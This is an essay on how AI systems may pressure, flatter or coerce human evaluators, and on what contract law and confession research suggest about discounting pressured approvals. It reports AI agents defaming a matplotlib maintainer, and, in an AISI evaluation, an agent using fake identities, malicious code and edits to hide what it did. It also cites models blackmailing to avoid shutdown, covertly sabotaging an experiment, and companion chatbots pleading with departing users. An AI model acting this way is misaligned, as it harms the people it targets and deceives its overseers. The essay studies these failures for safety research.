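The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided what gameable users would reward, so the results can't show how common such people are or how strongly they would respond. The model was also small and is now old. Williams and colleagues argue that this lack of realism matters less because even a tiny share of gameable users was enough to produce the behavior. That argument is convincing as long as the model can recognize those users, and commercial assistants that remember past conversations have plenty of information for doing so.

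The researchers also tried rewarding the model for results up to ten steps ahead, which in theory should encourage longer-term manipulation. Training became unstable and the harm did not noticeably increase, though it might with better training methods.

### The matplotlib case

Open-source software depends on maintainers, who review the changes that outsiders propose and decide which to accept. Many other people then run the code they approve.

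In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then wrote a blog post attacking him and linked to it in the discussion. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for his past contributions and personal information. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact.

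The agent did make one relevant argument in its comment on the closed proposal, where it told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had closed the proposal under a general policy, not because of a fault in the code, so this was a fair challenge to the policy. The agent's claims about his motives were irrelevant to whether matplotlib should accept the change. A maintainer who gave in after reading both the argument and the claims might not know which had persuaded him.

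It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on their computer. Activity records show that it published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that it was running autonomously. Its anonymous operator later came forward, described the project as a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary", but nothing about harming anyone.

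Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have done this alone, but noted that an operator could also trivially prompt one to do it. The distinction matters less for deciding whether to rely on a maintainer's approval than for assigning blame, since the maintainer faces the same pressure either way.

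Shambaugh did not give in, and the agent later apologized. He was unusually well prepared. He recognized the author as an AI, had already removed much of his personal information from data brokers' records, and had time to publish a reply. He believes a similar attack would work on the right person today.

### The Mythos 5 case

The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity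 to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

Fake supporters deceive the maintainer about how many people want the change, and they add pressure by making refusal feel like disappointing a group.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI found no real-world harm,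 but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

It was also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with a real person, because its reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by recreating the moment just before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

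After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample observed, even after 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect it held back partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. These experiments measured whether a model attacked, not how hard it pressed the maintainer.

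The team also found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The clearly invalid arguments the team identified all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists this kind of motivated reasoning among the alignment problems behind the incident. Williams and colleagues had seen something similar in their much smaller models, whose private reasoning became distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. An agent's account of why it contacted an evaluator is therefore weak evidence that the contact was innocent.

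### What two refusals can show

No one has reported that a developer trained a model on either maintainer's decision. The two cases show that agents will apply pressure while pursuing a task, but not that pressure has earned an agent a reward. In some training pipelines, it easily could. If a developer counted every accepted contribution as a success, much as Cursor counts edits that stay in the codebase, an approval won by a smear campaign would have counted as much as any other.

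Both attempts failed, but this is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Successful attempts are probably reported less often, because people who give in have reason to keep quiet and may not realize that an AI was involved, whereas people who resist have a good story to publish. This bias affects the AISI case less, because staff found it through unusual network traffic and then searched all 122 runs. But the case includes only one well-documented attempt to pressure a maintainer, and that maintainer was alert.

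The other evidence on threats comes from simulations. In experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. They also interpret the matplotlib case as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

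Newer simulations by Lynch and colleagues suggest that an agent may avoid the human altogether. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research assistant whose objections to an experiment had already failed. It interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. In one transcript, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and restart it. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced such failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But an agent with enough access has little need to pressure anyone for approval, and a pipeline that looks only for pressured approvals would miss this kind of interference.

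### When a machine pleads

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment on how people respond to a machine's plea. In it, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with a small humanoid robot and answering its questions. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

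Of the 43 people who heard the robot beg not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Hesitation was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it begged. If this effect carries over to software, an emotional message from an otherwise dry coding agent could be especially hard to ignore.

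Some people said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. They also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, whereas an evaluator who approves bad work is failing at her job. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot while an experimenter urged them on. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them continued to the maximum voltage. A paid rater with clear instructions may therefore resist pressure from an AI better than an ordinary user, who has nobody telling her what to do.

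Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, provide more recent evidence. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 farewells, while Flourish, a wellness app, never did. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

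The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and had to say goodbye. Some got a polite farewell, while others got a plea: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" After the plea, people stayed for an average of 42 seconds and sent 0.93 further messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after the polite farewell. A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people chatting much longer, for an average of 98 seconds and 3.60 messages.

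Guilt did not explain the effect. People who heard the plea and wrote back were often just being polite, and about a fifth of them reacted negatively. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues note that people may need a closer relationship than they can form in a single chat before they feel guilt, so guilt may play a role for someone who has used the same companion for a year.

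In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and imagined that they were using the app. Those who read the plea were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral farewell (an average of 70 versus 46 on a 100-point scale) and more inclined to criticize it to others (62 versus 35). The hint about one more thing to say did not have these effects.

The effect of a plea on training could depend on what the developer measures. Training a system to lengthen conversations would reward pleading, while training it on users' opinions would probably teach it to avoid pleading. Nobody outside the companies knows whether either kind of training produced the pleas in the audit, since developers could also have written them into the characters. The one clue suggests that there is no simple link between training for engagement and pleading. Williams and colleagues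 identify the company behind Chai as one that has published work on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps, at 13.5%, compared with 59% for PolyBuzz.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found a similar split between what people thought of a language model and what they did. In the study, 360 people talked about giving to charity with one of eight chatbots that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. People who talked to pessimistic chatbots felt worse and considered the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to donate more. This is only a hint, because the chatbots' overall personalities had no significant effect on donations. The chatbots were also appealing on behalf of a charity, not themselves.

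Evidence that an AI's distress raises the rating of its work is hard to find and may not exist. The results on robots, companions and charities suggest that distress might even lower the rating. They also suggest that a plea is more dangerous when the evaluator must make a yes-or-no decision, because a person can think less of a machine and still do what it asks. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing evaluators the same code with and without a plea from the agent that wrote it, then asking half of them to score the code and the other half to decide whether to put it into use.

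## When does the law refuse to rely on consent given under pressure?

Courts in England and the United States can release a person from a contract if she agreed to it under duress or undue influence. Duress means an improper threat caused her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. Undue influence means someone obtained her consent by unfair persuasion or by abusing a relationship of trust or dominance. An innocent third party, such as a bank that lent money in reliance on a wife's signature, can also lose its rights if she signed under pressure. A developer that trains on an evaluator's approval resembles that bank, since its system may have obtained the approval through pressure.

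Judges made these rules for contracts, gifts and mortgages, and they fit AI training only in part.

### Duress

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of American contract law, covers duress in sections 174 to 176. Under section 174, no contract is formed if one person physically forces another to sign, for example by seizing their hand and dragging the pen across the page. Section 175 covers threats, which are far more common. It applies when an improper threat induces the victim to agree and leaves them no reasonable alternative.

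Under Section 176, a threat to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as defamation is always improper. So is a threat of criminal prosecution, of a bad-faith lawsuit, or of a breach of contract that violates the duty of good faith. Other threats are improper only if the resulting bargain is unfair. These include a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making it, a threat that works mainly because of earlier unfair dealing, and other uses of power for illegitimate ends. If a human contributor threatened to publish lies about a maintainer unless he accepted some code, the threat would clearly be improper.

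Inducement depends on how this particular victim reacted. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), it does not matter that she is unusually timid. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Bilateral Contracts* (1999), a model instruction for juries, jurors consider the victim's state of mind, her age and her relationship with the person who threatened her, and ignore whether somebody else would have held out. (The state's highest court had reopened that last point in 1983.)

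*Barton v Armstrong*, which the Privy Council decided in 1973 on appeal from Australia, is the leading case on how large a part a threat must play in the decision to consent. Barton had signed a deed to buy out Armstrong, a business associate who had threatened to have him murdered. The trial judge found that Barton signed mainly because he thought the deal was commercially necessary. The Privy Council still released him from the deed, by three votes to two. It held that the threats needed only to be one of his reasons for signing, and that Armstrong had to prove they had contributed nothing. When the pressure is only economic, English judges have usually required that the victim would not have agreed without it.

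American courts enforce the requirement that a victim of duress had no reasonable alternative. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes cases in which victims lost because they could have gone to court, borrowed elsewhere or consulted a lawyer. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, by contrast, a supplier threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer, which needed them for a government contract, paid more. The customer could not find another supplier in time, and the New York Court of Appeals found duress.

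Kiener and Patterson think that this requirement is partly mistaken. They imagine a supplier who learns that a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part and demands five times the usual price. Paying would be ruinous, and so would missing the deadline, so a sensible manager could choose either. They call this coercion all the same, and use two measures from the philosopher Joel Feinberg to explain why:

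coercive pressure = cost of refusing − cost of complying

coercive burden = cost of refusing + cost of complying

Suppose refusing would cost the manufacturer $1.2 million and complying would cost $1 million. The coercive pressure is only $0.2 million, but the burden is $2.2 million. A test based only on whether the victim could reasonably have refused accounts for the pressure but not the burden.

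An evaluator nagged by a chatbot loses almost nothing by complying, and refusing brings her only a few more unpleasant messages. She can nearly always click "reject", so few pressured ratings would count as duress in court.

### Lawful threats

Threats are a normal part of business, and one like "Lower your price or I will buy elsewhere" does not invalidate a sale. English judges have struggled to decide when a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. The main authority is now the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021).

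Times Travel was a small family travel agency that depended very largely on selling one airline's tickets. By 2012 many of the airline's agents were suing, or threatening to sue, for commission they said it owed them. That September the airline lawfully ended its agency contracts and offered Times Travel a new one, in which the agency gave up its claims to unpaid commission. Times Travel signed, and sued two years later. The High Court released it from the new contract, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court sided with the airline.

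The case depended on whether the airline's pressure was illegitimate. English law requires both illegitimate pressure and causation for duress, and economic duress also requires the lack of a reasonable alternative. The Law Gazette reported that Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, did not find the airline's conduct reprehensible, partly because it genuinely believed that it was not liable. In a passage quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress*, he wrote that even a monopoly supplier can impose onerous terms, and that lawful pressure would rarely amount to duress in a commercial setting. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different test, based on whether the party making the threat had acted in bad faith.

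The law firm Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* stresses that the doctrine is narrow because the court gave only two situations in which it may apply. In the first, a person exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or the victim's family. In the second, a person facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable, then gets the claimant to drop the claim.

The emphasis is therefore on the conduct of whoever applies the pressure. Kiener and Patterson illustrate this with two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In *Boycott*, he tells the owner that he will stop coming unless she lets him in, which would cost the club $1,000. In *Slander*, he threatens to spread false rumors instead, which would cost the club the same amount. She lets him in both times. Her consent is valid in *Boycott*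 but invalid in *Slander*, although she feels the same pressure in each. Kiener and Patterson conclude that duress has little to do with the victim's mental state. The man in *Slander* can't hold the owner to her consent because of how he behaved.

For the same reason, hardship that the other party did not cause seldom invalidates consent. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a federal court in New York upheld a couple's sale of a painting, though they had needed the money to reach safety, because the buyer had not created their danger. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defends this approach on the ground that people in desperate situations need the power to make binding agreements more than anyone, and Kiener and Patterson adopt his defence. A patient with cancer, for example, must be able to give valid consent to surgery even though she has no good alternative.

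### Undue influence

Judges have treated some lawful conduct as unfair, and much of it falls under undue influence. Gatehouse Chambers, whose barristers acted for the airline, reports in *Lawful act economic duress* that Lord Hodge traced the rule on lawful threats to this older doctrine.

A well-known American example is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had gone 40 hours without sleep, when the district superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. By his account, they said that they had his best interests at heart and that he should resign immediately, with no time to consult a lawyer. They told him the district would dismiss him and publicize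 the arrest if he refused, but that if he resigned, nobody would hear of it and he could find work elsewhere. He signed a resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed a month later, but the district refused to take him back.

Odorizzi's claim of duress failed because the officials had a legal right, and even a duty, to begin dismissal proceedings, so their threat to do so was lawful. The court allowed his claim of undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", to go to trial. It did not decide whether this had happened to him.

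The court divided undue influence into two parts, a weakened person and excessive pressure. The weakness can be slight and temporary. Age, illness, grief or exhaustion can be enough. More of one part can make up for less of the other, so ordinary persuasion may be unfair to someone who has not slept for two days, and even a person in perfect health may be treated unfairly if the persuasion is extraordinary.

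To identify excessive pressure, the court listed seven signs:

1. The persuader raises the matter at an unusual or unsuitable time.
2. The parties complete the business in an unusual place.
3. The persuader insists on finishing it at once.
4. The persuader dwells on the terrible consequences of delay.
5. Several people work on one person.
6. That person has no independent adviser.
7. The persuader tells her that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

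Several signs together suggest that the persuasion was excessive, though no single sign is decisive. In a Michigan case that the court cited, a real estate broker and four others woke a landowner at one in the morning to get her to sign a commission agreement. They told her that the deal would collapse if she waited until daylight to get advice. In a California one, four relatives visited a pregnant widow a day or two after her husband's funeral and persuaded her to sign away her share of his estate. Another California case most resembles insistence by an AI system. An agent spent two hours beside the hospital bed of an injured woman in a cast, urging her to settle her claim for a small sum, and she signed to make him leave.

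The court also said the school officials could have avoided the problem by calling Odorizzi into the office a day or two later, during business hours. They could have told him about the charges they were considering and the option of resigning, then invited him to consult anyone he liked and reply the next day. The threat to his job would have been the same. An AI agent with a real reason for urgency could similarly state the problem once, attach the evidence and leave the evaluator time to ask a colleague.

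Judges apply the doctrine of undue influence sparingly. The *Odorizzi* court warned that people cannot use it to get out of bargains they regret, such as an unfashionable dress that a clever saleswoman talked them into buying, or desert land that the seller promised would be the next Palm Springs. A contracts teacher at the University of Miami School of Law, answering students in *Prior Posts*, calls *Odorizzi* exceptional because courts rarely find that an employer dominated an employee.

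### When the stronger party must explain

Undue influence mostly happens in private, and the victim may not be able to point to any particular threat or demand. Lord Nicholls set out the English courts' answer to this problem in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually known as *Etridge (No 2)*, a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

A person who claims undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she proves two facts, the judge can infer it unless the other side gives a satisfactory explanation. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

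In an 1881 case, for example, an impoverished father got his children to mortgage their expected inheritance to pay his debts. The judge had no direct evidence that the father had pressed them. But the children were still under his control and knew nothing of business, and the transaction benefited only him, so he had to justify it. He did not come to court, and the children won.

A court can infer undue influence only if both facts are present. If the transaction did not have to be suspicious, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, the law would presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. The more the transaction hurts the vulnerable party, the stronger the explanation must be. A claimant with direct evidence of pressure doesn't need the inference and can win even if the transaction looks innocent.

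In some relationships, including those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the judge presumes influence, and the client or patient need only show that the transaction was suspicious. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband a great deal out of affection. Lord Nicholls told judges not to treat a husband's natural exaggeration about his business prospects as misconduct.

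The victim does not have to show that she would otherwise have refused. According to *Undue Influence* (2002), an article in a Singapore law journal, the English Court of Appeal rejected that requirement soon after *Etridge*.

### What puts a bank on inquiry

The eight appeals in *Etridge* all arose from the same kind of transaction. A husband wanted to borrow money for himself or his business, and his wife offered her share of their home as security. When the loan was not repaid and the bank tried to take the house, she said that her husband had pressured her into signing. The bank had not pressured anyone and usually knew nothing about any pressure from the husband.

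Under English law, a bank must take precautions once it is "on inquiry". The House of Lords set the threshold for this very low. A bank is on inquiry whenever it knows that one person is guaranteeing another's debts and that their relationship is not commercial, even if it has no evidence of pressure. These arrangements are riskier than others because the guarantor takes on a debt and gets nothing obvious in return.

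The phrase "put on inquiry" is misleading, as Lord Nicholls admitted, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It must contact the wife directly and tell her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her. It must also explain that the purpose is to prevent her from disputing, once she has signed, that the documents bind her. She chooses the solicitor, who may also act for her husband. The bank sends the solicitor the relevant financial information and discloses any reason it has to suspect that her husband has misled or coerced her. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains in plain language that she could lose her home, and makes clear that the decision is hers. The bank waits for the solicitor's confirmation before it goes ahead.

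The wives' lawyers had called such legal advice a charade. Lord Nicholls accepted that some of it had been very poor, but he refused to make banks or solicitors certify that nobody had pressured the wife. Solicitors could not do this well, and it would be expensive and require intrusive questioning that most wives would resent. Nobody can check what a couple say to each other at home, so the precautions reduce the risk of undue influence without eliminating it. If the bank skips them and the wife proves undue influence, the bank loses its security.

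In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court extended the rule to loans that are only partly for one person's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with a builder, Nicholas Bishop. She owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building. In 2013 they remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank believed that most of the money would pay off an existing mortgage and buy another property, but it knew that £39,500 would clear Bishop's car loan and credit card. He secretly used £142,000 to pay his former wife. The couple separated, and Waller-Edwards could not keep up the mortgage payments from her pension.

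The trial judge found that Bishop had used undue influence, but three courts in turn ruled for the bank. They looked at the loan as a whole and decided that it was a joint one, since only about a tenth of it went to Bishop's own debts. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial loan pays off one partner's debts, the bank must follow the *Etridge* steps.

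Lady Simler's reasons are useful to anyone designing a rule for large numbers of cases. The bank's response has no gradations, because it either takes the steps or does not, so she saw no point in a finely graded trigger. The steps are cheap. Staff who process many applications can apply a simple rule consistently, whereas weighing each loan as a whole would be slow and would lead to disputes. Daniel Jukes disagrees, and Wilberforce Chambers' *Case Analysis* summarizes his view that the decision does not bring the certainty it appears to and is a wrong turn in the law. (A barrister from the same chambers acted for the bank.)

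Even under the simple rule, a bank cannot ignore specific warning signs. If they suggest that someone is coercing the borrower, the bank may have to investigate further. An ordinary joint loan to a couple does not put the bank on inquiry, meaning that it need not take precautions, because most such loans involve no undue influence and the borrowers would pay the extra legal costs.

American law has a related rule in section 175 of the Restatement. If someone outside the contract made the threat, the victim can still void the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or materially relied on the deal.

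In AI training, the evaluator is in the wife's position, the system is in the husband's and the developer is in the bank's. But the developer has less excuse than a bank, because it built the system and can usually read the conversation that preceded the judgment, whereas a bank can't hear what a couple say at home. The developer may not see pressure applied elsewhere, such as the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh. *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the earlier case on which *Etridge* rests, allowed a wife to escape a guarantee if the bank had notice of her husband's misconduct or if he was acting as its agent. A developer that deploys a system to collect ratings looks more like an employer whose salesman bullied a customer than like a lender unaware of the husband's misconduct.

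### After the consent

Physical force makes a contract void, meaning it never existed. A threat makes it voidable, meaning it stands until the victim chooses to cancel it, as LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* explains. Undue influence also makes a contract voidable. The boundary is less clear in New Jersey, where the courts describe contracts made under duress as void in their model instruction but add in a note that they may be only voidable.

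A victim can lose the right to cancel a contract if she does not complain within a reasonable time after the threats end, because a court can treat her silence as acceptance. In New Jersey, the party who wants to enforce the contract has to prove both that the threats had stopped and that she did not complain in time.

Independent advice before signing a contract is evidence that a person agreed freely, but it is not proof. Lord Nicholls observed that a person can fully understand what she is signing and still be under someone's influence. Similarly, an evaluator can know that a patch is faulty and still be under the influence of the AI being trained.

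Courts usually enforce a contract or cancel it, with little in between. *O'Brien*, as the UK Supreme Court describes it, was a partial exception. The husband had told his wife that the mortgage was limited to £60,000, and the bank could enforce it only up to that amount, although the overdraft had passed £154,000. A developer has more freedom than a judge because it can give a rating any weight from full to none.

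### Observable signs

The table lists each legal element beside the signs a developer could look for in its records. The last column gives a judgment of how much the element still matters when the aim is to learn how good the work is. The table does not cover how well software could detect these signs.

| Legal element | What a pipeline could observe | Does it matter for training? |
|---|---|---|
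| Improper threat | Messages that tie some harm to an unfavorable judgment | The threat matters, but its impropriety does not |
| Inducement | A judgment that changes after pressure, with no new evidence about the work | Yes, as a matter of degree |
| No reasonable alternative | No way to skip the item, end the conversation or pass it to a colleague | A little, as a clue to the strength of the pressure |
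| Weakened person | A long shift, a late hour, or signs of distress or dependence | Yes, whatever caused the weakness |
| Unusual time or place | Requests outside working hours or outside the review tool | Yes, as a warning sign |
| Haste and warnings about delay | Repeated demands for an immediate answer, or deadlines that nothing in the records supports | Yes, unless the urgency is real |
| Several persuaders | Several accounts or agents that support the same request | Yes, especially if one system controls them |
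| No independent advice | An evaluator who judged alone, or messages that discouraged her from asking others | Yes |
| Trust or ascendancy | A long history with the system, or reliance on it for personal advice | Yes |
| Transaction that calls for explanation | A high rating for work that failed tests or that other evaluators rated poorly | Yes, strongly when combined with signs of pressure |
| Later affirmation | Confirmation of the judgment after the messages stopped | Only if she actively reconsidered it |

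The combination of trust and a suspicious transaction may be the most useful idea in the table. An approval given under heavy pressure is sometimes correct because the work was good, and a surprisingly high rating is sometimes right because the evaluator noticed a strength that the tests missed. A developer that threw out every rating that disagreed with its automatic checks would lose the human judgments that provide new information. But a rating that the work does not explain becomes much more suspicious if the conversation contains another explanation.

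This approach would still miss cases where a system pressures someone into approving plausible but faulty work, because nothing about the approval looks odd at the time. The simpler *Etridge* threshold for banks is therefore also worth copying. A developer could arrange a small precaution, such as a second look at the work, whenever an agent has asked for the same approval several times or mentioned its own suffering, without anyone having to decide whether the pressure had succeeded. But if the trigger covered ordinary conversations, the precaution would burden many people to protect a few, as a rule for all joint loans would have burdened ordinary couples.

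### Where the analogy fails

A court decides whether it is fair to hold someone to an agreement, while a developer wants to know what a rating shows about the work. In *Times Travel*, the travel agency's waiver was binding because the airline had done nothing reprehensible. But the waiver was weak evidence about whether the airline owed the commission, because an agency that could not survive without the airline's tickets would have signed it either way.

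The same goes for *Boycott* and *Slander*, which have opposite outcomes in law. If the nightclub owner's decision were a rating of how well the man suited the VIP area, it would be equally worthless in both cases. So the impropriety of the threat, the element on which courts have spent the most effort, doesn't affect the rating's value as evidence. A tired evaluator's rating is weaker evidence even if her employer's quota exhausted her and the system did nothing wrong, although a court would treat her tiredness as mere circumstance. Impropriety could still matter for other decisions, such as whether to withdraw a system that threatens people.

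Causation does survive, but in a different form. Barton escaped his contract although he might well have signed it without the threats. If an evaluator would have approved a piece of work anyway, the pressure has taken nothing from the value of her approval as evidence. The trouble is that a developer can rarely know this about a single approval. It would have to compare many judgments, some made under pressure and some not, to see how often pressure makes people approve bad work. (The law of confessions is a closer parallel in this respect, since a false confession can convict an innocent person.)

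Earlier resistance can point to opposite conclusions in court and in a review log. The New Jersey Courts suggest asking whether the victim had resisted similar threats before, and cite a case in which a borrower's earlier resistance counted against his claim because it showed that the threat had not overborne his will. In a review log, however, an evaluator who rejects a patch five times and then approves it unchanged on the sixth request looks like someone the agent has worn down.

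Silence is also weaker evidence of acceptance when it comes from an evaluator than when it comes from a party to a contract. A person who has signed a burdensome contract has good reason to complain once she is free to, so her silence suggests acceptance. A paid rater who has moved on to the next item has no such reason, and a flattered user may not know there is anything to complain about. If a developer left evaluators to cancel their own judgments, as the law leaves victims to cancel voidable contracts, it would keep most of the judgments that flattery produced.

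The consequences of a mistake differ too. Courts presume that a signature is binding because lenders, buyers and families need to rely on it. A developer that wrongly discards a comparison loses perhaps a few dollars, by Lambert's estimate of what human data costs, so it can act on a much weaker suspicion. Discarding many comparisons may have other effects on training. An approval that lets an agent delete a database is closer to a contract. Delaying it has drawbacks, but a wrongful approval may be impossible to undo.

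A developer can also ask someone else, a remedy that courts lack. Only Waller-Edwards could consent to a mortgage on her home, so the most the law could do was give her advice and leave the decision to her. Lord Nicholls quoted an old English judgment that independent advice does not mean independent approval. But any competent reviewer can judge whether a patch works, so the developer can ask one whom the system has never contacted. If the question is which of two replies a particular user prefers, only she can answer it, and the developer would have to do as the law does, removing the pressure and asking her again.

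The law is least helpful on flattery and pity. Courts expect people to put up with sales talk, and the dress buyer in *Odorizzi* had no case although the saleswoman had "used all her wiles". Flattery by someone the victim trusts can contribute to undue influence if the transaction is also suspicious, but flattery alone is seldom enough. Lord Nicholls's remarks about wives and husbands imply that generosity out of pity or affection is usually free consent too. A rating given out of pity may be just as free, but it is no evidence of the work's quality. The sycophantic AI in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues earned its higher ratings without threats, a long relationship or time pressure, so a court would have had no grounds to set those ratings aside.

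## What have experiments on coerced confessions shown?

Experiments have shown that pressure can make innocent people confess, and that a confession made under pressure is usually weaker evidence of guilt than one given in answer to a plain question. Confessions resemble pressured feedback more closely than contracts do, because a confession is a claim about a fact. A detective wants to know whether the confession is true, much as a developer wants to know whether the approved code works. Researchers can stage an offense so that they know who is guilty, then count how often each style of interrogation produces true and false confessions.

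The parallel between suspects and evaluators is imperfect, because it probably takes less pressure to get a false approval than a false confession. A suspect normally knows whether she committed the crime, while an evaluator judges somebody else's work and may be unsure about it. Confessing also harms the suspect, whereas approving bad work may not harm the evaluator.

### Why courts distrust some confessions

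A judge may exclude a confession because the police coerced it or because it is likely to be false. For a long time courts treated these two grounds as one. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) recount in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* that until the 18th century, English common law accepted confessions however the authorities had obtained them. Courts then began to exclude involuntary confessions, partly because they might be false and partly to protect suspects' rights and discourage abuse.

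The U.S. Supreme Court separated the two grounds in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986). In August 1983, Francis Connelly walked up to a police officer in Denver and said, without prompting, that he had murdered someone. The officer told him he had a right to stay silent, but he kept talking and later led detectives to where he said he had killed a girl. The next morning he was visibly disoriented. A psychiatrist found that Connelly had schizophrenia and that he believed the voice of God had told him either to confess or to kill himself.

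The Colorado courts excluded his statements because they were not the product of a free will. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if coercion by the police helped to bring it about, and these officers had done nothing wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that a statement from a man in Connelly's condition might be "quite unreliable", but left that problem to each state's ordinary rules of evidence. Justice Brennan, dissenting, argued that the Court had always cared about free will and reliability as well as police conduct. He quoted an 18th-century treatise that would have excluded any confession obtained "by the flattery of hope, or by the impressions of fear". (Flattery there means false encouragement, not praise.)

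An approval's value as evidence depends on its reliability, the question that the Court left to the states. But the Court's reason for excluding coerced confessions is also useful. Rehnquist wrote that excluding unconstitutionally obtained evidence is meant to deter future violations, and such evidence may well be true. This reasoning suits AI training unusually well, because withholding reward for pressured approvals removes the system's training incentive to apply pressure. A developer might therefore withhold the reward even when the approved work was probably good, just as a court may throw out a true confession that police obtained by force.

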